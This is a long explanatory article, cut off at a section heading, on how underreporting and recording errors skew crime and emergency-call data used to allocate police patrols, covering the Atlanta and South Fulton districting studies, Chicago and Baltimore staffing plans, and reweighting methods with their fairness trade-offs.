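# Correcting skewed crime and emergency-call data before allocating public services, and the fairness trade-offs

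## How calls and incident records become staffing decisions, and where they mislead

Police departments use records of past emergency calls and crimes to decide which hours officers work and which streets they patrol. They also use these records to draw the boundaries of beats, the areas covered by one patrol unit, and zones, which are groups of beats under one command. In the United States, people make more than 240 million calls a year to 911, the national emergency number, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Understanding Police Enforcement A Multicity 911 Analysis*. Fire and ambulance services plan from calls in much the same way, but the dispute over skewed records is mainly about police.

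The dispute arises because recorded incidents differ from true incidents, which are all the incidents that occurred, recorded or not. Almost nobody observes true incidents directly. The reporting rate is the share of incidents in a place that reach the official record. CREST Research, a British centre for research on security threats, points out that a crime map correctly shows where crime is highest only if the share of crime unknown to police is the same everywhere, and that this share varies between cities and between neighbourhoods. A city divides its officers wrongly when its records miss a larger share of incidents in some neighbourhoods than in others. If the records missed exactly half the incidents in every neighbourhood, the city would undercount its crime but still divide its officers correctly.

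### From a break-in to a line in a database

Police usually learn of a burglary only if someone tells them. They heard of about 41% of US burglaries in 2024, so most probably never entered police records. That estimate comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which government interviewers ask a national sample of households about crimes they have suffered, whether or not police heard of them. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), which reports the survey's results, says victims may stay silent because they fear reprisal, don't want to get the offender into trouble, doubt that police could or would help, or consider the matter private or too trivial.

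If the householder does ring, the call is recorded as a call for service, which is a request from the public for police, fire or ambulance help. The call-taker opens an event in the dispatch computer and reduces several minutes of often confused talk to a label of one or two words from a fixed list. This step can raise the count as well as lower it. Three neighbours who ring about the same broken door may produce three events instead of one if the call-taker doesn't notice that the calls match. Some calls are about incidents that never happened. Most burglar alarms are false, and in 2021 police in Milton, Ontario, went to a reported homicide that turned out to be a prank.

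The officer who responds may then label the call differently from the call-taker. Simpson and Orosco (2021), in *Re-assessing measurement error in police calls for service*, compared the call-taker's label with the one the officer chose on closing the call, and then with the crime report, if the officer wrote one. They studied 515,155 telephone calls to police in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix, between 2013 and 2019. Call-taker and officer agreed on 85% of calls overall, but on only 51% of assaults and 58% of domestic disturbances. Officers closed 80% of burglary calls as burglaries, and 73% of those led to a burglary report, so about 58% of burglary calls ended in a burglary report. About 38% of drug calls ended in a drug report.

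For some of the other 42 burglary calls, the officer's new label is an improvement. A neighbour may report a burglar who turns out to be the owner, locked out. Simpson and Orosco had no recordings of the calls and did not observe the scenes, so they measured disagreement between the labels, which includes both errors and corrections of errors.

Some losses at this step are deliberate. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites documented cases of police discouraging victims from filing complaints to hold down the figures for serious crime. Incidents can also be downgraded without any intent to distort the figures. In an older study of Boston cited by Simpson and Orosco, the incidents that call-takers first rated as more serious were the most likely to end up with a lower priority or a different label,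 possibly because call-takers were being cautious. In the UK, police crime figures lost their designation as National Statistics in 2014 because of evidence that records were inaccurate.

A planner can therefore choose from at least two databases, each with different errors. The call database includes false alarms and duplicates, but it also keeps calls for which officers chose not to write a report. The crime-report database leaves out many of the false alarms and duplicates, but it also omits whatever officers chose not to write up.

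### Records that exist because police were there

The records discussed so far all began with a member of the public. An officer-initiated record exists because police were present and noticed or looked for something, such as a driver without a seat belt or a man carrying drugs. In Chandler, officers opened 285,247 of about 1.06 million events, or 27%, and four in five of those were traffic stops.

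These records reflect where officers were as much as what residents did. Drug offences are the clearest example because, as CREST Research notes, many have no direct victim who could call. If a city doubles patrols in one district, it will probably record more stops and drug arrests there even if residents' behaviour hasn't changed. Planners who then use those records to assign patrols risk creating a feedback loop, sending more officers to the same district and recording more offences there.

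Crime-forecasting programs mark hotspots, small areas where they forecast the most incidents. PredPol, one of the largest US vendors, has stated that it leaves out arrests, drug offences and traffic citations, and Azavea, which built a rival product called HunchLab, has said that its crime data come from victims' reports. Excluding arrests is a fair reply to criticism of arrest data, but it doesn't account for crimes that victims don't report. In a simulation patterned on Bogotá, Akpinar and colleagues showed that victims' reports alone can put hotspots in the wrong districts.

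It helps to keep calls for service separate from officer-initiated records, because the number of calls depends on residents' willingness to call, while the number of officer-initiated records depends on patrol. If an analyst adds them together, no single correction factor will correct the total.

### How much crime the police hear about

*Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026), the US survey's newest release, came out in October 2026. It gives early counts of victimization for 2025 but no reporting rates, so the percentages below, the share of victimizations that police learned of, are from Tapp and Coen.

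| Offence | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 45% | 48% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| All property crime | 30% | 31% |
| Burglary | 42% | 41% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |

Reporting rates differ widely between offences, and some of these differences are stable. Year after year, police hear of about three in four stolen vehicles and one in four other thefts. A map of all recorded property crime therefore gives vehicle theft far more weight than its share of actual incidents justifies.

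The robbery and rape figures need more care. In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, gave half its sample a new questionnaire. The table's 2024 figures come from the half that kept the old one, which had 109,341 people, compared with about 240,000 in a normal year. It is hard to believe that the share of robberies victims reported really rose from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024. Akpinar and colleagues quote the 2018 survey, which had robbery at 63% and rape or sexual assault at 25%. Compared with those figures, robbery looks low in 2023 and perhaps high in 2024, while for rape 2023 is the outlier. Correction factors taken from either year alone would therefore be unreliable.

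A planner needs to know what share of crimes police record, but the survey asks only whether police found out about them. If police hear of 60% of incidents in a district and record two thirds of those, 40% of incidents appear in police records. The survey's percentages are best read as an upper limit on the share recorded.

The true reporting rates may be even lower than those in the table, because the new questionnaire finds more crime than the old one did and police may never have heard of most of the extra incidents. The crime analyst Asher (2026) observed in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the difference is generally greater for offences that victims often leave unreported. For 2024, the old version gave 2.0 rapes or sexual assaults per 1,000 people and the new one 3.2, while both gave 2.2 robberies. Vehicle theft is an exception, because most victims report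 it, yet the old version gave 6.3 thefts per 1,000 households and the new one 8.9. The agency warns against comparing the two versions, and its final report on 2025 is due in 2027.

### Which way the skew runs

The evidence that people in poor or mostly Black neighbourhoods call the police least is weaker than commonly expected, even though they may have the most reason to distrust the police. Research cited by Akpinar and colleagues found that 44% of assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender were reported, against 25 to 33% for other racial pairings. Researchers have also found a link between neighbourhood disadvantage and reporting for simple assault, but not for robbery or aggravated assault.

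The 2024 survey does not support the expectation either. Police learned of 51% of violent crimes against Black victims and 48% of those against white and Hispanic victims. These differences are smaller than the year-to-year changes in the Black and white figures. The share known to police was lower for Asian, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander victims, at 40%. For victims in households earning under $25,000, it was 39% in 2023, the second lowest of the five income bands, and 56% in 2024, the highest.

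Reporting also varies by where victims live, and again not in one direction. Wang and Thompson (2025), in *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023*, pooled four years of interviews to get steadier estimates. Police heard of 38% of violent crimes against people living in urban areas, 43% in suburban areas and 51% in rural ones. For robbery, however, the urban rate was higher than the suburban rate, at 63% compared with 49%. These categories describe where the victim lives, not where the crime occurred, and they are far too broad to describe a police beat.

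National averages by race or income can hide a great deal of local variation, and a single district may have its own history with its police, so these figures don't prove that any particular neighbourhood reports well. They do show that a department needs local evidence before it raises its counts wherever residents are poor or Black. Otherwise, it might add incidents to places that already report more than most.

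### From records to patrols

The simplest way to estimate demand from the stored records is to count calls. The usual alternative is to measure workload, the officer time that calls in an area consume, including travel and time on scene. Using data from Baltimore, the University of Chicago Urban Labs showed that the number of calls and the hours spent on them can lead to different conclusions about where police effort goes. Their measure added up the time of every officer on scene but left out call-takers, follow-up investigation and any reports taken after the call closed, so it probably understates the work.

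Crime counts alone would be a poor guide to either. In Simpson and Orosco's data, only about 15% of the telephone calls were labelled as crimes, such as theft, burglary or assault, when they came in. The rest included suspicious circumstances, alarms, disturbances, traffic collisions and welfare checks, and each still needed an officer.

Missing calls can make an estimate of police workload in hours less accurate than a simple count of calls, if the missing calls are the long ones. A domestic dispute that keeps two officers busy for an hour uses as much officer time as a dozen ten-minute alarm checks by one officer. A frightened partner may decide not to call the police, whereas an alarm goes off whether or not the householder trusts them.

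The department may then use the estimate to divide units between districts in proportion to demand. It may draw beats with roughly equal workloads, so an area that under-reports ends up in a larger beat, with one unit covering more streets. Or it may send patrols to forecast hotspots, in which case the same area gets fewer patrols.

### Two districts and ten units

Suppose two districts each have 500 incidents in a month, but 60% are reported in the first and 40% in the second. The department therefore records 300 incidents in the first district and 200 in the second. If it divides ten patrol units in proportion to these records, it sends six to the first district and four to the second. With a full count, it would have sent five to each.

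Each unit in the first district covers about 83 actual incidents, and each unit in the second covers 125. The allocation would still look perfectly fair to anyone working only from the department's own files, because they show 50 recorded incidents for every unit.

The counts are easy to correct if the two reporting rates are known. Dividing 300 by 0.6 and 200 by 0.4 gives 500 incidents in each district. If both districts had reported 40% of incidents, each would have 200 on record, and the city would split its officers correctly without adjusting the data, although it might still employ too few overall.

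It also matters where the second district's incidents went missing. Suppose residents of each district called about 300 incidents, but police in the second wrote up only 200 of theirs. A planner who used calls would assign five units to each district, while one who used crime reports would assign six to the first and four to the second. But the same counts of 300 and 200 would also appear if each district reported half of its incidents and the first had 600 while the second had 400. The six-four split would then be correct, and moving a unit to the second district would be a mistake.

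Fair staffing can be defined in several ways, and a city can seldom satisfy all of them at once. The discussion so far has used only one. Equal units per resident means each district has the same number of patrol units per thousand residents. Equal units per incident means each unit covers the same number of incidents, and the example shows how much the allocation depends on whether recorded or true incidents are counted. Equal response time means callers wait equally long for the first unit to arrive, wherever they live.

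People who study or run these systems have taken five positions on what to do. A city can plan from the calls as they are. It can give some records more weight than others, or filter out the least trustworthy. It can model who reports incidents to estimate the missing ones. It can leave the records alone and build fairness into the allocation. Or it can stop using police records for this purpose.

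## The case for planning from recorded calls as they are

Police don't send a car to an incident nobody reports, so an unreported burglary takes up no officer's time and keeps no other caller waiting. If the aim is to divide the work of answering calls, planners need to know how many calls came in rather than how many burglaries happened. They also need to know where the calls came from and how long each one kept officers busy. The dispatch computer stores most of this information.

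The case for using recorded calls uncorrected depends on what the plan is for. In the earlier example, two districts have equal crime but 300 and 200 reported incidents. If calls take equally long, giving the first district six patrol units and the second four is the right way to divide the work of answering them, though a poor way to divide protection against crime. With five units each, callers in the first district would wait longer.

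Balancing the workload between zones can also shorten the average wait, because waits grow faster than workload. Suppose a zone has three patrol units and each call occupies one unit for 31.2 minutes, the average time on scene in Atlanta. At three calls an hour, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 5.6 minutes for a free unit. At four calls an hour, the wait is about 16 minutes. If one such zone gets two calls an hour and its neighbour gets four, the average wait across all calls is about 11 minutes. Moving the boundary so that each zone gets three calls an hour would halve that average with the same number of units.

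### How Atlanta redrew its zones

The best-documented example is a redesign of Atlanta's police zones that Zhu, Wang and Xie worked on with the city's police from 2017 to 2019 and describe in *Data-Driven Optimization for Atlanta Police Zone Design*. Atlanta had six zones and 81 beats. When a unit is busy, others in its zone take its calls, but units rarely cross into another zone, so an overloaded zone gets little help from a quiet neighbour.

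The department had drawn the map in 2011, and the city's population had since grown quickly. In 2018 the average response time for high-priority calls, such as those about violent crime, was 9.5 minutes. In Zone 2, which covers the north of the city, it was 13.5 minutes. Response time is the wait for a free unit plus the unit's travel time.

Zhu and colleagues first predicted each beat's call rate from the rates in adjacent beats, its own rate the year before, and census figures such as population, household income and the age of housing. They used dispatch records to estimate the two parts of workload: the travel time between each pair of beats and the time officers spent on scene.

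They then used the hypercube queueing model, which Larson published in 1974, to work out how busy the units in a zone would be, given that the units cover for one another. Each unit is either free (0) or busy (1), so a zone with three units has eight possible states, from 000 to 111. When a call comes in, the nearest free unit takes it and changes from 0 to 1, then returns to 0 when it finishes. If every unit is busy, the call joins a queue.

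From the call rates and service times, the analyst can calculate the long-run share of time the zone spends in each state. A unit's workload is the share of time spent in states where that unit is busy, and a zone's workload is the sum for its units. The number of states doubles with each added unit, so a zone of 14 beats has 16,384 states. When Zhu and colleagues tested the model on past years, the workloads it predicted were within 6.7% of the real ones.

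The model simplifies real dispatching by sending one unit to each call and answering queued calls in order of arrival. Atlanta's dispatchers clearly put urgent calls first, since in the year before the redesign high-priority calls waited about 3.6 minutes for a unit and the average call waited 17 minutes.

The last step was to choose a map. Let w(k) be the workload of zone k and m the average workload of the six zones. Zhu and colleagues looked for the map with the smallest value of

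(w(1) − m)² + (w(2) − m)² + … + (w(6) − m)²

This sum, which they call the workload variance, is zero if every zone has the same workload, and squaring makes one very overloaded zone count heavily. They wrote the choice as an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each beat and zone, a variable is 1 if the beat belongs to the zone and 0 if it doesn't, and each beat must belong to exactly one zone.

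Without further limits, the best solution might include zones made of scattered pieces. The programme therefore requires each beat to send one unit of an imaginary flow to a single collecting beat in its zone, passing only through adjacent beats of the same zone. A beat cut off from the rest has no route, so the programme rejects the map. A separate limit keeps zones compact, because long, thin ones lengthen journeys.

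Atlanta's beats can form more than 10⁵⁹ maps, and running the queueing model on one map could take two minutes. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran it on 1,000 slightly altered designs for each zone and fitted a formula that adds or subtracts a fixed amount of workload for each beat that moves. They still couldn't search every map, so they used simulated annealing, which makes small random changes and sometimes accepts a worse map to avoid getting stuck. This method finds good maps but doesn't guarantee the best one.

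The police wanted few changes, so the researchers considered only plans that moved six beats or fewer. The department chose one that moved four. Zone 2 lost seven square miles, mostly to Zones 6 and 1, and Zones 3 and 4 did not change. The city council approved the plan in February 2019, and the police adopted it on 17 March.

### What changed after March 2019

Zhu and colleagues compared the year before the redesign with the year after it, stopping in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Workload variance between zones fell by 43.5%, and the gap between the busiest and quietest zones fell from about 21,400 hours of work a year to about 13,700. The average response time to high-priority calls fell by 5.8%, or about 41 seconds.

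| Zone | Boundary changed? | Minutes, year before | Minutes, year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 11.94 | 13.92 |
| 2 | Yes | 11.61 | 10.59 |
| 3 | No | 10.91 | 12.06 |
| 4 | No | 12.99 | 9.36 |
| 5 | Yes | 13.57 | 10.34 |
| 6 | Yes | 9.81 | 9.80 |
| Whole city | | 11.90 | 11.21 |

The redesign probably helped even out the workload, since moving a beat to another zone moves its calls too. But other things were also changing. Zone 1's workload fell by 9% even though it gained territory, and Zone 4's fell by 12% with no change to its boundaries. The citywide workload fell by about 4%, after several years of growth.

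The evidence on response times is much weaker. Zhu and colleagues compared Atlanta only with its own earlier years, although they call one of their checks "difference in difference", a method that normally compares a place that changed with one that didn't. Zones 3 and 4 offer a rough comparison, because their boundaries didn't change and units seldom cross between zones. High-priority response times improved by 3.6 minutes in Zone 4, more than in any redrawn zone, but worsened by more than a minute in Zone 3. If response times can change that much where the boundaries stayed the same, the citywide gain of 41 seconds could easily have happened without the redesign.

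The average response time for all calls rose 5.3%, from 29.7 to 31.3 minutes. It had risen 11.7% the year before, so the redesign may have slowed the increase, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't show that either.

The citywide average of 9.5 minutes for 2018 doesn't fit well with the 11.9 minutes for the year to March 2019, which comes from a later set of records in a different format. In those records, high-priority calls in Zone 3 had an average travel time of 17.7 minutes before the redesign and an average response time of only 10.9 minutes, even though response time is supposed to include travel. This makes the reported 25% cut in citywide travel time for high-priority calls hard to trust.

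The Atlanta case is good evidence that a city can even out its workload by moving a few beats, but not that callers got help sooner as a result.

### South Fulton's forecast

The researchers moved whole beats between zones in Atlanta, but in South Fulton, a nearby city of about 98,000 people, they redrew the beats. In *Data-Driven Optimization for Police Districting in South Fulton, Georgia*, Zhu, Bukharin and colleagues (2020) started with seven beats dating from the 1970s and laid a grid of 1,187 squares over the city, each about a third of a mile across.

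They had 69,170 calls from May 2018 to April 2019. For each square and month, they multiplied the number of calls by the average time police took to deal with one. They then forecast calls using the numbers in neighbouring squares, the number in the same square the month before, and eight census measures. Census areas are larger than the squares, so they divided each area's figures among its squares in proportion to land area, which assumes that people are spread evenly across the area.

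The forecasts let the city plan for growth instead of only fixing last year's imbalance. But they forecast calls, so if residents of a square rarely call the police, the model will tend to predict few calls from that square in the future.

To decide how many beats the city needed, the researchers repeatedly split the busiest beat in two. The variance fell sharply up to 15 beats and only slowly after that, so they chose 15 and adjusted the boundaries by simulated annealing. On the 2019 workload, the variance fell by 93%, from 142.9 to 10.1.

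That figure exaggerates the gain in fairness. Going from seven beats to 15 roughly halves the average work in each, so the variance would fall by 78% even if the beats stayed just as unequal in relative terms. A better measure is a beat's typical distance from the average workload, as a share of that average. It fell from 31% to 18%, a real but smaller improvement. The plan also cut the heaviest workload in any beat from 66 hours of call work a day, far more than one car can do, to no more than 24.

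The city council approved the design in January 2020. All these results were calculated before the change, and Zhu and colleagues give no measured response times from afterwards. A before-and-after comparison would also have to account for new vehicles, because the department was adding 41 to support the new beats, according to a news headline that Xie lists in *Data-Driven Policing*.

### Chicago and Baltimore

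In slides for a public hearing in April 2026, the Chicago Police Department's *Workforce Allocation Study + Community Policing Assessment* argues that staffing that is equal on paper doesn't produce equal service, because people in busier areas wait longer. Equity in this sense means that callers in busy districts no longer wait the longest.

The University of Chicago Crime Lab had earlier built a model for the department on the same principle. Police leaders wanted officers to spend no more than 60% of their time answering calls, leaving the rest for paperwork, community work and patrol. According to the lab's *Workforce Allocation Summary*, the model first uses past records to calculate the share of time each car spent on calls. It then adds a second car to share the busiest car's work, assuming this halves the load (from 90% to 45% each, for example), and repeats the step until no car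 is over 60%. Chicago never put the model into practice.

The newer study, by Matrix Consulting Group, uses 2024 dispatch data and a similar standard. Its target is 40% proactive time, the share of a shift left over after calls. According to the Chicago Police Department's advance summary, *Workforce Allocation Study*, the citywide average is already about 40%, but proactive time varies widely between districts despite fairly even staffing.

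Near West and Chicago Lawn have the least proactive time, and Matrix recommends giving them 70 and 65 more officers, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Chicago Police Deployment Study Calls for More Officers, Increased Civilian Staffing* (2026). The results for the districts with the most proactive time drew a stronger reaction. *Overstaffed?* (2026), a post on the anonymous police blog Second City Cop, quoted a news report that put proactive time at 63% in Lincoln, on the North Side, and 56% in Englewood, on the South Side. By this measure, Englewood is the second most overstaffed district in Chicago, though it had 141 shooting victims in 2025.

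Lincoln's 135 officers spend 37% of their time on calls. About 83 officers could handle the same calls if they spent 60% of their time on them, so the district has around 50 to spare. By the same calculation, Englewood would lose 53 officers.

Matrix proposes that every district keep its officers instead of making those cuts, and that the city add 273 where proactive time is short. City That Works' *What could Chicago do with 600 more police officers?* (2026), an article in a local policy newsletter, points out that Matrix calculated the department would need only seven more officers if it could move them freely. But the labour contract bars the department from moving officers without their consent out of a district they have bid for, and residents and their council members resist losing them.

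If Chicago rebalances, it may struggle to tell whether callers benefit. *Chicago's 911 system is missing critical data on police response times*, from the Investigative Project on Race and Equity, reports that three in ten calls made in 2026 had no record of when police arrived.

Baltimore has gone further and redrawn its police districts. A 2019 state law, the Maryland General Assembly's *Baltimore City* act on police districts, requires the police commissioner to prepare a redistricting plan after every ten-year census. The new districts took effect on 9 July 2023. The Baltimore Police Department (2023) listed equalising officers' workload across posts, the city's name for beats, among the main goals.

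*Redrawn*, an article by Beck published by Esri, which supplied the mapping software, describes how the city's staff used five years of calls and more than 200,000 crime records. They started from fixed points such as police stations and hospitals, built districts outwards, and weighed workload against driving time and district size. Officers who knew the streets pointed out oddities in the old boundaries, such as a trucking depot with its entrance in one district and its loading docks in another. Beck writes that the new map balanced the workload across all nine districts, but gives no figures.

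Enlarging a police district so that it covers more calls is fair to its residents only if the district also gets more officers. The Banner's *Proposed Baltimore police districts would lump more violent crime into the most violent districts*, an analysis of the draft map, concluded that equity would depend on whether the department then moved enough officers into the busier areas. The department replied that the small Eastern and Western districts had to grow to balance workloads, and both points can be true.

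### When few calls don't mean little need

Need is harder to define than workload, but it includes the help people would want from the police whether or not they call. Planning from calls treats low workload as a sign of spare capacity, which can be a serious mistake if people have stopped calling because they expect nobody to come. Slow service then leads to fewer calls, the records show less work, and the next plan assigns fewer officers.

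The researchers who build these models accept that changes in service could affect how often people call. The University of Chicago Crime Lab assumed that adding a car would leave the number of calls unchanged, but warned that frustrated residents might be holding back calls and might call more once service improved. In Atlanta, call rates changed after the zones were redesigned, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the new zones might have been a cause.

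The newsletter A City That Works raises this objection to Matrix's study. Police in Chicago's 4th District, on the South Side, took an average of 53.5 minutes to reach low-priority calls, compared with 25.3 minutes in the 20th (Lincoln) District. It also compares calls with homicides, which police almost always learn about. In 2024 the 20th District had 9,788 calls for every homicide, compared with 961 in a South Side district that the newsletter calls the 3rd in one sentence and the 4th in another.

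A tenfold gap is too large to dismiss as chance, even though homicide counts vary from year to year, but it doesn't measure how many calls are missing. Most calls have nothing to do with violence. A district with many shops, alarms and traffic collisions will have more calls per homicide even if everyone reports everything, so estimating unreported need requires a model of who reports.

Distrust can make calls less accurate as well as less frequent. Vital City's *Cities Aren't Putting Police Officers Where They're Needed Most* cites a finding by Chicago's Inspector General that some callers in violent neighbourhoods falsely report a gun because they believe the police will otherwise take too long to arrive.

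If people have stopped calling because busy cars are slow to respond, planning from workload should partly correct the problem. The data show that the cars are busy, so the district gets more officers, response improves, and any extra calls count in the next plan. This only works if the department repeats the planning, as Matrix recommends. If people don't call because they distrust the police, there is no such correction, because the cars look idle and the department treats them as spare.

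Englewood could be a case of the second kind. Calls take up 44% of its officers' time, and that work would have to grow by 36% to reach the 60% limit. Englewood is therefore short of officers by Matrix's standard only if more than a quarter of the potential call work never reaches the police, which is a large share. In Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix, only about 15% of telephone calls came in labelled as crimes, so doubling the number of reported crimes would have added only about 15% to the calls there. But Englewood has far more violence than Chandler, and violent incidents can keep several officers busy for hours, so it could still be missing that much work.

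The best reply to the objection is to plan response and preventive patrol separately. A department can staff for response using calls, because only calls produce a response, and plan preventive patrol from other evidence, such as homicides and shootings. A City That Works comes close to this view. It accepts that officers must come when people call, and suggests a higher target for proactive time in violent districts where trust is low. With a target of 56% instead of 40%, Englewood would have no surplus officers.

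The finding in that example also depends heavily on the target, since "overstaffed" means only that a district has more officers than its calls and the target require. Matrix can measure how long calls take, but call records can't show that 40% is the right share of time to have left over, or that a quiet district and a violent one should have the same share. According to the newsletter, Matrix didn't explain where the figure came from.

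Planning call response separately from preventive patrol is sound in principle, but departments don't always do it. Baltimore uses calls for both. Beck describes a tool called Hot Streets, which gives each district commander a map of the 20 blocks with the most calls to help decide where to send proactive patrols. The argument that an unreported incident needs no car doesn't support that use, because preventive patrol is supposed to reach trouble before anyone calls, and a block where people have given up calling won't appear on the map. Vendors who defend crime forecasts because they rest on victims' reports face the same problem.

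## The case for reweighting or filtering the records first

A city can try to correct its records before mapping them, so that a block where people have given up calling still appears on the map. An analyst corrects the data once, and the department can then use them in any forecasting or districting software, including commercial products whose code it can't change. Xi and Yu (2025) add in *FairReweighing* that weighting the data takes little computing time and doesn't require staff to tune a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. A city could also publish its corrections so that residents could see how much it had raised or lowered each district's count.

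Analysts use four main techniques: weighting each record by its reporting rate, giving groups of neighbourhoods equal influence on the forecast, removing inputs that stand in for race, and adding artificial records. Only the first uses an estimate of how many incidents are missing, so the other three can make a forecast look fairer without correcting for unreported incidents.

### One over the reporting rate

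The oldest technique comes from survey sampling. If a survey is less likely to reach one kind of person, each person of that kind it does reach should count for more. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, traces the idea to Hansen and Hurwitz in 1943 and its standard form to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

The same reasoning works for incidents. Let p(i) be the chance that incident i reaches the official record. If n incidents did reach it, then

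estimated true incidents = 1/p(1) + 1/p(2) + … + 1/p(n)

If one in five incidents is recorded, each record counts as five incidents. The estimated total is right on average, because each incident adds five to it a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of one.

When a single rate applies to a whole district, the formula divides the recorded count by that rate. In the earlier example, 200 records at a rate of 40% represented 500 incidents. The formula can also correct the mix of offences. At the US rates for 2024, 41 recorded burglaries represent about 100 burglaries, and 75 recorded vehicle thefts represent about 100 vehicle thefts.

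Reweighting only multiplies existing records, so it can't recover incidents in places where none were recorded. If a map square has five incidents in a month, each with a 20% chance of being recorded, there is a 33% chance that none are recorded. The estimate for that square is then zero whatever weight the analyst uses. If residents never report a certain offence, the recording probability p is zero and the formula is undefined.

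Scaling up a small count also scales up the random variation in it. The table shows possible outcomes for a square with ten incidents and a 20% reporting rate.

| Incidents recorded | Weighted estimate | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11% |
| 1 | 5 | 27% |
| 2 | 10 | 30% |
| 3 | 15 | 20% |
| 4 or more | 20 or more | 12% |

In a square with ten incidents and a 60% reporting rate, reweighting counts each record as 1.67 incidents, so the estimate can't go above 17 even if all ten are reported.

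This is a serious problem when a department picks hotspots. If a city has 100 squares of each kind, about 12 of the low-reporting squares will have estimates of 20 or more. These will top the list even though all 200 squares have the same amount of crime. A department using the weighted records would then send too many patrols to low-reporting squares, whereas the raw records would have led it to send patrols elsewhere.

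### Testing the weights in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues tried this correction in their simulation of Bogotá. Their conditions were better than a real city's because they had set the reporting rates and knew them exactly. They divided the city into one-kilometre squares and each day marked the 50 squares with the highest forecasts as hotspots.

Without correction, the forecast marked only about a fifth of the right number of hotspots in Usaquén, where victims reported 13% of crimes. In Kennedy, where they reported 28%, it marked about 26% too many. Akpinar and colleagues divided the forecast for each square by its district's reporting rate. In the districts they show, this brought the average number of hotspots closer to the right number or left it just as close.

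After the correction, the forecast could still mark the wrong squares within a district. In Usaquén, it marked squares with visibly less crime than a forecast based on complete data would have required. Dividing by a district's reporting rate raises the count in every square there by the same factor, so it can't show which squares happened to lose the most records.

The noise in this test was probably greater than in a real city, because Akpinar and colleagues saved computing time by simulating one fortieth of Bogotá's population, which left few crimes in each square. But they assumed that everyone in a district reports at the same rate, which makes the task easier than in practice. They point out that a city would need separate surveys in hundreds of small areas to correct each square properly. District weights are therefore much better suited to dividing officers between districts than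 to choosing streets for them to patrol.

Statisticians have ways to reduce the noise, but each has a drawback. The method in *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) raises the smallest probabilities to a minimum value. If a city set that minimum at 25%, 130 records from a district with Usaquén's reporting rate would count as 520 incidents instead of 1,000. The estimate would be steadier, but the district would again look safer than it is.

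Another option is to pull unreliable estimates towards the values a regression predicts for similar areas. Čiginas (2026), in *Diagnostics-guided variance-inflated Fay-Herriot estimation from non-probability samples*, proposes making this adjustment largest where the weighted data are weakest. For a police department, this would remove many false hotspots, but it would also flatten a real one in a neighbourhood with few records.

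These remedies don't help much if the reporting rates are wrong. In the comparisons in *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008), inverse weighting was noisier than the alternatives even with correct probabilities, and it broke down with incorrect ones. Errors distort estimates most where reporting is lowest. If a planner assumes that residents of a district report 30% of incidents when they report 20%, the estimate is a third too low. If the planner assumes 70% and the true rate is 60%, the estimate is only 14% too low. Few cities have measured reporting rates by district.

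An analyst also has to choose the right records to weight. In a call database, a weight of five turns three calls about one broken door into 15 incidents, and it multiplies false alarms too. For officer-initiated records, the relevant chance is that police were there to notice anything. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proposes filtering such records by the chance that the forecast sent a patrol.

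### Giving groups equal weight

A city that doesn't know its reporting rates can weight groups of neighbourhoods instead. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, examine a widely used formula by Kamiran and Calders:

weight = (share of rows in the group × share of rows with the outcome) ÷ share of rows with both

Suppose a forecasting model trains on 1,000 rows of data. Each row covers one map square during one shift and shows whether police recorded a crime there. A crime appears in 10 of the 200 rows from the east side, or 5%, and in 90 of the other 800, or about 11%. Each east-side row with a crime gets a weight of (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ 0.01 = 2, and each crime row from elsewhere gets 0.89. After smaller adjustments to the rows without a crime, both areas have a crime in 10% of their weighted rows.

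The formula makes recorded crime equally common in the two areas without requiring an estimate of how much crime went unrecorded. The weights correct the data if the true rates are equal and the east side under-reports, but they wrongly raise the east side's forecast if it really has less crime.

Ionescu and colleagues measured the harm these weights can do when the records are accurate. They ran 3,000 simulations of 10,000 people each, with health care rather than policing in mind. In one setting, a minority group made up 20% of the population and had the higher true rate, 13.5% compared with 10%. Weighting raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group.

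The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an analyst who checked only that figure would have missed the change. Small groups lose most because the weights pull every group towards the overall average, which is always closest to the rate of the largest group.

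Ionescu and colleagues accept that the same weights may help where a group's cases are under-recorded. A city therefore has to know whether a low count reflects less crime or less reporting, and the US survey figures suggest that residents' race or income isn't enough to tell which.

The best result for group weighting on crime data comes from Xi and Yu, who extended the formula to numerical outcomes such as crime rates. They predicted recorded crime per head in 1,994 US communities and tested whether communities with the same recorded crime received the same forecast, whether or not most of their residents were white. Weighting cut one measure of the link between race and the forecast from 0.191 to 0.022, where zero means no link. It also reduced the share of the variation in crime that the model explained from 63% to 56%.

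That is a large gain in fairness for a modest loss of accuracy. But Xi and Yu assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate and fair, and leave experts to check this. If police in one community record only half of its burglaries, the method uses the halved figure as the true count.

A simpler kind of group weight corrects only for size. With two groups, each row in group g gets a weight of n ÷ (2 × n(g)), where n is the total number of rows and n(g) is the number from that group. If one group has 100 rows and the other has 900, the weights are 5 and 0.56, so each group has a total weight of 500. Oversampling has much the same effect, because it copies rows from the smaller group until the two are equal in number. This can help if a model has too few examples of some kind of neighbourhood to fit it well. Copying rows can't replace missing incidents, since a copy of a row with 40 recorded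 crimes also has 40.

### Removing inputs that stand in for race

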